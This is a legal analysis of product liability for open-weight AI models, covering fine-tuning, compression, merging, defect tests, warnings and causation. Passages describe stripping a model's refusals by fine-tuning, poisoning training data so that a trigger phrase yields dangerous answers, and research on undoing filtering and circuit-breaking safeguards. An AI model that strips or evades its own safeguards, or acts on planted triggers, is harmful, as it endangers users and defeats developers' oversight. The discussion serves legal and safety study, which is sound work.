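In New Jersey, a developer's responsibility for a fine-tuned model depends on how specifically the developer must have foreseen the change. Every developer of an open-weight model knows that somebody will alter it. If that were enough, the developer would be responsible for every dangerous variant, which is close to the "absolute liability" that the *Robinson* court feared. But if the developer had to foresee the particular mistake, such as a hobbyist training the model on a dosing table with a misplaced decimal point, it would almost never be liable.

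A sensible court would consider the kind of change made to the model. A developer can foresee that people will tune its model for medicine, and that others will try to remove its refusals. It has no particular reason to foresee the faulty table. Inviting people to modify a model therefore makes many changes foreseeable, but not all. The claimant must also show that the developer could have prevented the change or made it less dangerous, which depends on whether safeguards that resist removal were feasible.

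In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), the founder of Drupal, a free program for building websites, proposes instead to hold each person responsible for the choices they controlled. The developer would be responsible for training, testing and release, and whoever builds the product would be responsible for its permissions and deployment. He argues that Drupal is not responsible for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with it, but its maintainers are responsible for how they handle reported security flaws. This is closer to *Soler* than to *Robinson*, because a developer would remain responsible for a poor decision before release even if somebody else made a worse one later. The proposal does not settle how much the developer and the product builder should each pay.

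### The fine-tuner as manufacturer or assembler

A fine-tuner can be sued, and the developer can also cite the fine-tuning in its own defense. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that people who modify models can create new risks by improving their capabilities or compromising their safety features. A fine-tuner who does either has a good deal in common with a manufacturer.

In *Michalko v. Cooke Color and Chemical Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a contractor who rebuilds part of a machine to its owner's specifications can be strictly liable to a worker whom the machine later injures. A firm that fine-tunes a model according to a customer's instructions could face the same argument.

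No court has decided how much training turns a base model into a new product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a state bill with a definition based on material changes to the model. Under the common law, the best guide is probably *Soler*'s combination of function and danger. Teaching a general model to recommend doses changes both, but giving it a friendlier tone may change neither, even though the training alters millions of weights.

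A commercial fine-tuner does not avoid liability by showing that it changed the model very little. If it supplies the whole model under its own name, it is answerable for defects it inherited, like a company that assembles a car from other firms' parts. In a state that protects sellers who do not manufacture, it might claim to be only a reseller, but that claim is hard to maintain when it has deliberately changed the model's behaviour.

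The original developer may still be liable even if the fine-tuner has made something new. Soler could still sue the original manufacturer even if a jury decided that his employer had substantially altered the machine. Experts disagree about who should bear primary responsibility. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thinks liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology. In Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, he adds that the deployer may have a claim against the original developer, depending largely on how the deployer fine-tuned the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. Lemley's view fits open-weight models better, because the laboratory cannot see or correct what the deployer does with them.

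Strict liability does not apply to a fine-tuner who has no commercial motive, however much he changes the model. It probably does not apply to a hospital that fine-tunes a model only for its own doctors either, since the hospital has not distributed the model. In both situations, patients would have to prove negligence, for example by showing that nobody tested the model after training it.

The start-up that sells the app to the patient remains exposed to strict liability in all four cases below. The cases differ in who else is likely to be held liable.

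### Compressing a model without changing its purpose

Compression stores each weight less precisely, for example by rounding 0.8271 to 0.83. This makes the file smaller and lets the model run on a cheaper computer. Suppose a hobbyist compresses the base model, changes nothing else and republishes it for the start-up to use.

The original developer is the most likely to be held liable, if it distributes the model commercially. Compressing a model resembles the minor processing that courts have refused to treat as a substantial change. One decision cited in *Soler* gave no weight to the fact that suppliers had delivered lead as ingots rather than airborne particles.

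Responsibility depends on whether the uncompressed model makes the same mistake. The patient's lawyers can download the original and ask both versions the same dosing questions, repeating each one because a model's answers vary. If both recommend a dangerous dose about 3 per cent of the time, the compression is irrelevant. If the original does so about 3 per cent of the time but the compressed version does so 9 per cent of the time, the hobbyist has increased the danger and may be liable in negligence for failing to check. The developer would then argue that the change caused the overdose, but under *Soler* it could still be liable if a flaw in its model contributed.

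### Tuning for a medical task

Suppose instead that a software company fine-tunes the base model on medical records and sells the result to the start-up. The software company would most likely be responsible. It chose the data and gave the model a new and riskier purpose, so a court could easily call it the manufacturer of a medical model.

Because the company sells the model, the patient does not have to prove whether a defect came from the company's data or from the base model. If a hobbyist had done the same work for free, the patient would need evidence of carelessness, such as training data the hobbyist never checked.

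The base model developer's liability still depends partly on where the error came from. If the base model already mixed up its units, as in the earlier example, and the medical records never mentioned the drug, fine-tuning would have left the flaw in place and the patient could sue the developer too. If the error came entirely from the company's records, the developer has a strong defence even in New Jersey because, although it could foresee medical tuning, it had no practical way to check the records.

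### Removing safeguards on purpose

Now suppose someone deliberately removes the model's refusals and publishes the modified version. The start-up uses it because it gives more direct answers. A patient asks the app whether she can double her dose, and it says yes, although the original model would have refused to approve it.

The person who removed the refusals would most likely be liable along with the start-up, usually in negligence because people often publish such versions for free. The patient would have to show that the original model reliably refused this kind of request. If it approved the double dose almost as often as the modified version did, removing the refusals may have made no difference, and the case would then be about the original model.

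The developer has a strong defence in New York because the facts closely resemble those in *Robinson*. The patient could try to show that the refusals were as poorly designed as the shield in *Hoover*, but that court repeated that manufacturers need not make safety features impossible to circumvent. In New Jersey, the developer's liability would probably depend on whether it had a practical way to make the refusals harder to remove. If none existed at release, the patient would have to argue that the developer should not have published the weights.

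The dissent in *Robinson* offers some support for that argument. Judge Fuchsberg would have let the jury find Reed-Prentice negligent for supplying a dangerous machine to a customer it knew would misuse it, much as a person may be negligent for handing a loaded gun to a child. But Reed-Prentice had visited its customer's factory, whereas a developer that uploads weights knows that some downloaders will remove the safeguards but not which ones. Even Fuchsberg's reasoning would have to be extended to cover that developer.

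### Merging two models with different authors

People can combine two models without retraining them, for example by averaging their weights. This usually works only if both descend from the same base model. Suppose one person tunes a model for medicine, another tunes one to give short, confident answers, and a third merges the two. The medical model gave a range of doses with advice to be cautious, but the merged model gives a single dose that is too high.

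The person who merged the models is most likely responsible, because they created the combination and were the first who could test it. The developers of the two models can use the component-parts doctrine as a defense if their own models were not defective.

Responsibility depends on whether either model gave the dangerous answer before the merger. If the medical model already recommended excessive doses, its author supplied a defective part and shares the responsibility. If both models recommended them, the lawyers should test the base model they came from, since its developer may have introduced the error. If the error appears only in the merged model, the patient's claim is against the person who merged them.

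## What would make an open-weight model defective?

If the patient's lawyers trace the overdose to the base model, they still have to show that the model was defective. Every language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so one wrong answer does not prove a defect. The lawyers must prove different things depending on whether they blame how the developer produced the file, the model's design or a missing warning.

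### A corrupted or poisoned file

A manufacturing defect is easiest to prove if the published file differs from the one the developer meant to publish. Suppose a fault during the upload garbles some of the weights, and the damaged model confuses two drugs with similar names. A file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, changes if even one number in the file does. If the fingerprint of the uploaded copy differs from that of the developer's own copy, a patient harmed by the mix-up can show that the model departed from its intended design, and the developer's care is no defence.

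Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction, the damage must also have happened before the file left the developer's possession. A developer therefore has a good defence if it uploaded a sound file and an attacker later replaced it on the host's servers.

An attacker can poison a model before its release by planting documents where the developer is likely to collect training data, so that the model learns to give a dangerous answer whenever a certain phrase appears. The flaw looks like a design defect because every copy contains it and every fingerprint matches the original, but it fits the reasoning for a manufacturing defect because the developer never meant to include those documents. A cannery that unknowingly uses contaminated meat, for example, has a manufacturing defect even if every tin in the batch is bad. The claimant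 would need the developer's records to show what data the developer had meant to use.

Ordinary mistakes, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms, are harder to classify. No developer wants its model to make them, so if a model's "intended design" includes everything the developer hoped for, every dangerous answer is a manufacturing defect, however careful the developer was.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, contrasts AI safeguards with airbags in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026). Manufacturers design airbags to inflate in response to particular physical triggers, so an airbag that does so has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. But developers give AI safeguards goals such as "filter harmful content", so every failure, even an unavoidable one, departs from what the developer intended. Geistfeld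 calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would ask instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect.

A court could also avoid the tax by following *Ledesma*, in which the Supreme Court of Texas required a manufacturing defect to be a deviation from the manufacturer's specifications. For a model, those would be the planned training data and training method. If a model trained as planned still behaved in an unwanted way, that would be a design defect, if it was a defect at all.

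### The malfunction doctrine

Sometimes a product fails so plainly that the claimant need not identify the flaw. Ramakrishnan explains that many states let a jury infer a defect from a clear malfunction, much as the *Escola* jury could infer negligence from an exploding bottle. The claimant must usually rule out other likely causes, such as misuse or a bad repair.

Defect doctrine suits some model failures better than others. Even a good model occasionally gives the wrong drug dose, so a user's overdose alone is weak evidence of a defect. A model that urges a distressed user to kill himself is more clearly defective.

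Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule in negligence, which would also reach developers with no commercial motive. He suggests courts could define a malfunction either as conduct that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a violation of a clear safety expectation. Either definition would let a claimant reach a jury without expert evidence of carelessness. He argues that claimants need this help because much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside experts have worked for those companies or depend on them for access to models.

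Before a jury could blame an open-weight base model, the patient would need to rule out changes made by everyone who handled it after release, including the hobbyist's training data and the start-up's instructions. But unlike an exploded bottle, the original weights remain intact, and anyone with a copy can test them. The patient's lawyers therefore have less need for a doctrine that lets a jury infer a defect, and a judge may wonder why they rely on an inference when they could run a test.

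### What an ordinary consumer would expect

California lets a claimant prove a design defect in either of two ways. Under one, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), a design is defective if the product "did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected" when used or misused in a foreseeable way. Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions* describes this test as a minimum standard of safety and notes that jurors may draw on their own experience and judge with hindsight. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the Supreme Court of California limited the test to products that people can judge from ordinary experience.

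The consumer-expectations test works reasonably well for the start-up's app. A patient who asks a medical app for a dose expects one that will not put her in hospital, and jurors can understand that without an expert. The test works less well for the weight file, because the people who download it are mostly programmers who know that models make mistakes, and the patient has never heard of the file, so she has no expectations about it.

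Courts have faced this mismatch before. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product a criminal had turned into a bomb, because the claimant had not shown that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan calls such reasoning "malformed", since the person who needed protection was not a farmer. A developer could still use the same reasoning to contest a claim by anyone injured by a stranger's use of its model.

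Geistfeld argues that consumers do not expect a product to be free of risk if they have received an adequate warning about its inherent dangers. That is sensible when the injured person saw the warning. But if only the start-up read the developer's documentation, a court would have to decide whether a warning to the start-up lowers the level of safety the patient may expect.

### Weighing risks against benefits

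The other way to prove a design defect in California is the risk-utility test in jury instruction 1204, which Ramakrishnan reprints. The jury weighs the "gravity of the potential harm" and the "likelihood that this harm would occur" against the cost and disadvantages of a safer design that was feasible "at the time of manufacture".

The jury should compare the model as released with the same model plus the missing safeguard. A developer will want to tell the jury about everyone who uses its model to translate letters or write software, but those benefits are no reason to reject a safer design that would keep them.

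Suppose that a safer design would cost the developer $3 million and make the model $2 million less useful, a total burden of $5 million. Whether it is worth having depends on what happens to the safeguard after release:

| | Safeguard survives | Fine-tuning undoes most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without the safer design | $12 million | $12 million |
| Expected harm with it | $4 million | $9 million |
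| Harm prevented | $8 million | $3 million |
| Burden | $5 million | $5 million |
| Leaving it out is | unreasonable | reasonable |

The safeguard is worth its burden only if it prevents more than $5 million of harm. If it would prevent $8 million when nobody tampers with it, and a share *s* of that protection survives, the condition is

8*s* > 5,

so more than 62.5 per cent of the protection must last. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can expect most of a safeguard to survive. A developer of an open-weight model has to ask how easily downloaders could remove it, and how many of them would.

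Nobody will have figures this exact at a trial, so the burden of proof matters. In California it falls on the developer, so missing evidence counts against the design. In a state where the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design, that lack of evidence may defeat the claim.

### Filtering the training data

One possible alternative design is a model that never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that might be relevant to weapons.

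A program checked every document for terms such as "pathogen" and immediately cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents. In one version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. That share should be smaller for a bigger model, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the number of weights.

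The researchers tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. Because always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, they removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone, and ran a second test that never presented the options side by side. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no decline on unrelated subjects.

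O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning each model on two passes through 24,453 documents about the missing subject. This took about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, and 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the subject. By comparison, the researchers report that attackers can consistently undo earlier safeguards for open models within several hundred steps.

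The comparison with "circuit breaking" is especially relevant to well-meaning fine-tuners. Circuit breaking is applied after ordinary training and scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. It worked about as well as filtering until somebody changed the weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. In the table, circuit breaking alone belongs nearer the right-hand column and filtering nearer the left.

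Filtering also has limits. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage. Adding circuit breaking prevented that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands more. They suspect good training material would be harder for an attacker to get, because the questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Their models were small and less capable than other open models of the same size.

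Ramakrishnan, writing a year later, thinks research into robust safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. A developer would quote him to a jury. But a reasonable alternative design only has to prevent enough harm to justify its burden, even if some users can break it. For dangerous biology, a filter that uses under 1 per cent of the training computation is a strong candidate.

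The date of the release affects this argument. A developer that published its model before August 2025 can say that nobody had shown filtering to work at this scale against such long attacks. A developer that published later will find it harder to say this, especially as several leading companies have said they filter their training data, though without giving precise details.

The jury should also consider the useful knowledge that filtering removes. O'Brien and colleagues treated knowledge of virology as something to remove, and left it out when they checked whether the models had kept useful biology. A vaccine researcher would count its removal as a loss. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that fine-tuning a model so that nobody can use it to cause a pandemic would also limit legitimate research.

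Filtering would help our patient much less than the victim of a biological attack. A model can't teach virology it never learned, but it may still make up a dose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The patient would do better to propose training the model to decline dosing questions unless the app supplies a reference table. Filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, so such a model might still be useful to a pharmacist. But this design would rely on refusals, which fine-tuning can weaken.

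### A smaller model, or no download

A developer could instead publish a smaller, less capable model. This would reduce some risks of misuse, but smaller models usually make more mistakes, so the patient might get worse advice. The developer could also use *Klem*'s argument about Teflon, since downloaders who want a model to write complex software have no use for one that cannot.

The claimant's most ambitious proposal would be that the developer should have kept the weights on its own servers. On this view, offering them for download is a design choice, like selling a machine without a guard. The hosted model would give the same answers, but the developer would keep control of the weights. Paid access might have worked just as well for the start-up, which only needs a model that answers questions.

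The developer would answer that people download weights to do things they can't do through a server. A hospital may want to keep patients' records on its own computers, and a researcher may need to examine the weights themselves. Without the file, these people would lose the product itself rather than just a feature. Proposing server access as the safer design also creates a problem for the claimant, because the Los Angeles judge in the social media cases held that a hosted platform is a service. In that court, the safer "design" might not be a product.

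The developer has the stronger argument here. Hosted access replaces the download for some customers but not for those who need the weights, and it is hard to call a design an alternative version of a product if it removes the product's main purpose. Under California's instruction, a jury might still consider hosted access and count the loss of privacy and research as disadvantages. In a state that requires a reasonable alternative design, a judge could end the claim by ruling that hosted access is a different product.

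The Third Restatement's commentary leaves room for liability without proof of an alternative design, but only for products with "low social utility and high degree of danger". A general-purpose model with many ordinary users is unlikely to qualify.

Ramakrishnan concludes that some careless releases involve no design defect. He imagines a developer that has a very useful model, for which no effective safeguard exists, and gives it to someone plainly unfit to have it. The developer's fault lies in handing the model over, so the right claim is negligence. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court took a similar approach to medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company can breach its duty of care by marketing a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A claimant suing over open weights would need a court to extend that rule, since most people can use the model safely.

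### Are weights designed?

A more basic difficulty with the design test is that nobody chose the individual weights. Ramakrishnan describes them as "discovered rather than designed", though he accepts that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, is part of the design. If the prompt tells the model to please its users and the model then endorses a user's delusions, a jury can sensibly consider a different prompt.

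Suppose a developer tested its model too little and missed a dangerous tendency. In Ramakrishnan's view, telling jurors to consider the cost of "an alternative design" would either confuse them or be an indirect way of asking how much testing the developer should have done. California's negligence instruction is more direct, since jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, had already answered a similar objection from Choi. She argues that a claimant can support a products liability claim by citing the developer's choices, including how it set up the training, cleaned the data and tested the model. Ramakrishnan quotes this and calls it "true enough", but replies that the products framework can still distort how important those choices seem. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar support Sharkey's side in *Deconstructing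 Design Decisions*, arguing that technologies "do not just come about" and that courts must examine the choices behind machine learning.

Sharkey is right about training data. Developers are designing a model when they choose its data. O'Brien and colleagues chose which documents to leave out, and this measurably changed the models' knowledge. Similarly, a chemist who chooses a glue's ingredients has designed the glue, even if she has to test it to learn how strong it is. A jury can understand a claim that the developer should have used different training data.

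Ramakrishnan is more persuasive about testing and release. Further testing doesn't change the weights unless the developer acts on the results, and the best response may be to delay or cancel the release. These decisions matter more for open weights because the developer cannot intervene later. A claimant who can show both bad data and a hasty release should plead design defect and negligence, and ask for jury instructions that separate the two claims. Otherwise, a jury that finds no design defect may never properly consider the decision to release the model.

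### Warnings in the documentation

Developers usually publish a document with the weights, often called a model card, that describes the model's uses and limitations. This is the obvious place for a warning, and a claimant could argue that the model was defective because its card lacked one.

The start-up learns nothing new from a general statement that the model can make mistakes, but it would know what to check if the developer disclosed that the model confused milligrams with micrograms in 3 per cent of tests. The claimant's argument is strongest if the developer had that result and did not disclose it. If the developer never ran the test, the claimant has to show that the developer should have known about the risk.

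A line saying "not for medical use" also protects developers less than they may hope. According to notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability*, the claimant must first show that the injury occurred during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, and the defendant must then prove misuse. A developer that knows companies build medical apps on its model can hardly call that use unforeseeable just because its model card forbids it.

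A good warning also does not excuse a bad design. In *Chavez v. Glock* (2012), a pistol case quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, a California appeal court explained that a seller can be negligent even if it gave every reasonable warning, because the foreseeable harm may still outweigh the design's usefulness. If the developer could have corrected the unit error at little expense, it should have done so instead of only warning about it.

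Sharkey would extend the duty to warn to dangers that other people add. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers of equipment such as turbines can have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, she suggests that the maker of an image generator may have to warn, or build in safeguards, once it learns that people are fine-tuning the generator on sexual images of children. But *DeVries* was a maritime case, so state courts need not follow it. The Court also limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part, and an image generator does not need abusive images to work.

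### After the upload

Some flaws become apparent only after thousands of people have used a model. Section 10 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to give a warning after a sale if a reasonable seller would have given one. Sharkey argues that AI developers' responsibility therefore doesn't end with testing a model before release and writing up the results.

The conditions in section 10 are easier to meet for cars than for downloadable models. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must also be able to identify the people who need the warning and reach them effectively, and the risk must be serious enough to justify the effort. A car maker can write to registered owners, but a developer whose files anyone can download anonymously may have no list of users. Even a complete list of those who downloaded the model from the developer would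 not include the start-up, which got its copy from the hobbyist.

If the duty to warn depends on whether a developer can reach its users, it could discourage the sensible precaution of collecting contact details. A developer that asks downloaders for an email address can warn them later, and so is more likely to have a duty to do so. A developer that asks for nothing can argue that it has no way to contact them. A court could reduce that advantage by expecting every developer to post a notice on the model's page, which costs almost nothing, though people who already have the file may never look at the page again.

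A duty to recall fits even less well. Under section 11 of the Third Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically required the recall, or if the seller voluntarily began one and carried it out carelessly. An open-weight developer cannot retrieve files that others have downloaded, and a user who has spent months fine-tuning the old version would have to repeat that work on a corrected one.

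The developer has much more control over future downloads. Suppose it learns in March that its model confuses units, but it leaves the file up without a warning. Someone who downloads the model in June receives a product the developer already knows is dangerous. A claimant could treat that as an ordinary failure to warn at the time of supply, without relying on section 10. A developer that discovers a serious flaw should therefore withdraw the old file, or at least put a clear warning beside it.

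## Proving the cause, misuse by others and defendants who cannot pay

The developer of a defective model is liable only for injuries that the defect caused. The patient who took the overdose must therefore prove that the start-up's app was running this developer's model, or a variant of it, and that the defect led to her injury. Even then, the developer may escape liability if there was a superseding cause, meaning a sufficiently unexpected event between the release and the injury.

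The patient should be able to identify the model. The start-up knows which file it runs, and a court can order it to hand over its records. The file's fingerprint will match that of the hobbyist's variant on the hosting site, and the page for a variant commonly lists the base model.

To prove that the defect caused the harm, the plaintiff must show what would have happened without it. Suppose the model recommended a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5, but the pharmacy had printed the same wrong dose on the bottle. If she would have followed the label anyway, the model's error made no difference.

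### Why downloads are hard to trace

When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer has none of the logs it would keep if it ran the model itself. Any records are on the user's machine, and a criminal has strong reasons to delete them, although a start-up may keep them for business reasons.

Ramakrishnan argues that this can reward the riskier form of release. Suppose a developer expects criminals to use its model in ten attacks if it keeps the weights on its servers and in thirty if it publishes them, and each attack does $1 million of harm. If victims can trace eight of the ten attacks to the model but only three of the thirty, and win every case they can trace, the developer expects to pay $8 million for the safer release and $3 million for the more dangerous one.

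The problem arises under both negligence and strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence at least counters it, because a court can find that publishing the weights without a good reason was itself careless. He is right that a court can do this, but it helps less than he suggests, because a victim who can't show which model the attacker used will usually lose the negligence claim too.

Investigators sometimes find out which tools an attacker used. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes a criminal who left a server open to the internet. On it, the security firm CloudSEK found stolen data, attack tools and notes in Russian for getting an AI coding agent, OpenCode, to resume its work. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the agent was part of the operation.

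Even evidence this good leaves gaps. OpenCode can connect to different models, so its presence does not identify the model's developer. The attacker succeeded only through leaked passwords and one unpatched piece of software, so a developer would argue that the attacker could have broken in without its model.

### An attack on a hospital

Deliberate misuse raises another difficulty. Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model and uses it to write ransomware that locks a hospital's computers. Doctors cannot see a patient's records, so her treatment is delayed and she suffers permanent injury. Such an attack is plausible. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026) reports a September attack in which criminals combined human and AI work and stole a school group's financial data.

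The attacker is plainly liable. The developer will argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, and the success of that defence will depend largely on whether the crime was foreseeable. A 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organisation RAND found that most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if that harm was reasonably foreseeable (findings reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability*, 2024). But some courts require the harm to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse liability even when it was.

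A developer would find it hard to claim that nobody expects criminals to use AI. In October 2026 CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. But a link to AI in general is weak evidence about any one model, and a developer is entitled to have its decision judged by what it could have known at release.

Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, if a defendant's conduct was careless because it made someone else's crime likely, that crime does not excuse the defendant. Ramakrishnan cites the example of *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Supreme Court of Florida held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against a thief stealing it to kill people. If a developer's own tests showed that its model could break into hospital networks unaided, a patient could argue that the risk of an attack like this one was the reason not to publish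 the model.

Most models are not so similar to anthrax. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into a digital wallet, and another that sends emails so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software more widely. He thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold either developer strictly liable, because the same ability makes each model both useful and dangerous. Courts have similarly ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. But Ramakrishnan also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

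In a strict liability claim, the hospital's patient must also identify a defect. A model that writes effective attack software for a criminal may be doing the same thing it does for a security tester. If she argues that the model's refusals were too weak, the developer will reply that the attacker could have removed stronger ones too.

### Gun makers and a token exchange

No court has decided a case like the hospital's. The closest precedents concern guns and financial software, and they are only analogies.

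In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals considered whether gun makers owe a duty of care to people shot with illegally acquired guns. One claimant, Stephen Fox, was permanently disabled when a friend shot him. The friend had apparently bought the gun from the boot of a car, and nobody ever found the gun. Fox and the other claimants said that manufacturers had oversupplied states that had weak gun laws, knowing that traffickers would take the surplus to New York. The federal trial judge dismissed their products liability claims but let a jury decide whether the companies had marketed their guns negligently. The jury found for Fox against three companies.

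The Court of Appeals, answering questions from the federal appeals court, held that the manufacturers owed no such duty on the evidence presented. Thousands of people a year could have brought similar claims, and several sellers, and often a thief, stood between a manufacturer and a shooting. The court said of the guns themselves that "if anything, the problem is that they work too well". The claimants also had not shown that different marketing would have kept the gun from Fox's friend.

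An open-weight developer can use nearly all of this reasoning. It has even less contact with the attacker than a gun maker has with a gunman, and its model has many more innocent uses than a gun. But the court said the result might be different if a manufacturer knew, or had reason to know, that particular distributors were regularly supplying traffickers. A New York appeal court later relied on that exception in *Williams v. Beemiller*. According to the New York Appellate Digest, the appeal court distinguished *Hamilton* because the claimants there could not connect specific manufacturers to the criminals.

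The comparison with gun makers is imperfect because, like DuPont, a gun maker can stop supplying a customer. An open-weight developer can't cut off people who have already downloaded its model, so its decision to release matters more. Congress also gave gun makers special legal protection in 2005, which AI developers lack.

The second analogy comes from Uniswap, an exchange where people swap digital tokens through automated programs called smart contracts. Investors who lost money on worthless tokens issued by fraudsters sued the company behind the exchange because the defendants they really wanted were "unidentifiable", as Judge Katherine Polk Failla put it in a passage quoted by CryptoSlate. She dismissed their federal claims in 2023. According to Croke Fairchild (2026), she compared the lawsuit to suing the payment app Venmo over a drug deal and left any remedy to Congress.

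The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *Nessa Risley v. Universal Navigation Inc* (2025), writing that it "defies logic" to hold the author of computer code liable under a federal securities statute for a stranger's misuse of it. The order is not binding precedent, and it sent the state-law claims back to Failla, who dismissed those too in March 2026. To prove that Uniswap had aided the fraud, the investors needed to show that it actually knew of these particular scams and substantially assisted them. According to Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators*, general warnings about scams on the exchange did not prove that it knew of them. The National Law Review's *Token Fraud Decision Sets Limits on Crypto Platform Liability* (2026) adds that Failla compared Uniswap to WhatsApp, which does not substantially assist a drug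 dealer who arranges a sale on it.

Developers will quote these rulings, but *Hamilton* supports their position better. The rulings concern securities law, fraud and consumer protection statutes, and the investors lost only money. A patient suing in negligence must prove that a reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of attack and taken precautions against it, not that the developer knew about her attacker.

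### Rules that make causation easier to prove

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that negligence claims against AI developers will often fail on causation, because nobody can tell from a model's inner workings whether a skipped safety test would have prevented the injury. He concludes that developers should be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the burden of proof in cases like this.

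One way they do so is the heeding presumption. If a manufacturer failed to give a warning, many courts presume that the user would have read and followed it. This could help a start-up that downloaded the base model directly, as well as its patients. In the example, however, the start-up got its copy from the hobbyist and may never have looked at the developer's documentation. The presumption doesn't help in the hospital case, because no warning would have deterred the attacker.

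A 1998 Second Circuit decision is more helpful, and its facts resemble the overdose. According to Quimbee's *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a Navy hospital's pharmacy gave Patricia Zuchowicz a prescription for 1,600 milligrams a day of the drug Danocrine, twice the recommended maximum. She developed a serious lung condition and died during her lawsuit. Her lawyers had to show that the excess, not the drug at its proper dose, had made her ill. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

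Under that reasoning, a developer that carelessly failed to test its model's medical answers would struggle to keep a case over a dosing error from reaching a jury. Weil's concern is also less serious for open weights, because the patient's lawyers can download the model and run the test the developer skipped. If the error appears in the first hour of testing, a jury can readily infer that the developer would have found it. The parties could still dispute whether the developer would then have corrected the model or withheld it.

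But *Zuchowicz* helps a claimant only after she has identified the defendant, because the source of the prescription in that case was undisputed. If the hospital's patient does not know which model the attacker used, she needs a different rule.

Ramakrishnan cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) as an example of a court reversing the burden of proof. A father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. The Supreme Court of California required the motel to prove that its carelessness had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A claimant could compare the missing lifeguard to the missing logs of a model's use. She would first have to persuade the court that releasing the model without any way of tracing its use was negligent, and she would still need some evidence pointing to the developer she is suing.

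### Could developers pay by market share?

The most radical solution is market-share liability, which the same court created in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later neither she nor the companies could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

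Under the court's existing rule, if two careless hunters fire at once and nobody knows which of them hit a bystander, each must pay unless he proves that the shot was not his. The majority found that this rule did not fit a case involving 200 companies, most of which were not in court. It held instead that if Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Three of the seven judges dissented because a company might have to pay even though it had probably not injured the claimant.

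The arithmetic works because every company made the drug to the same formula, so a company with 10 per cent of the market created about 10 per cent of the danger. Models differ. Suppose three developers' models could each have helped the hospital's attacker, and the third is eight times as dangerous per download as the first:

| Developer | Share of downloads | Danger per download | Share of total danger |
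|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 30% |
| Second | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| Third | 10% | 8 | 40% |

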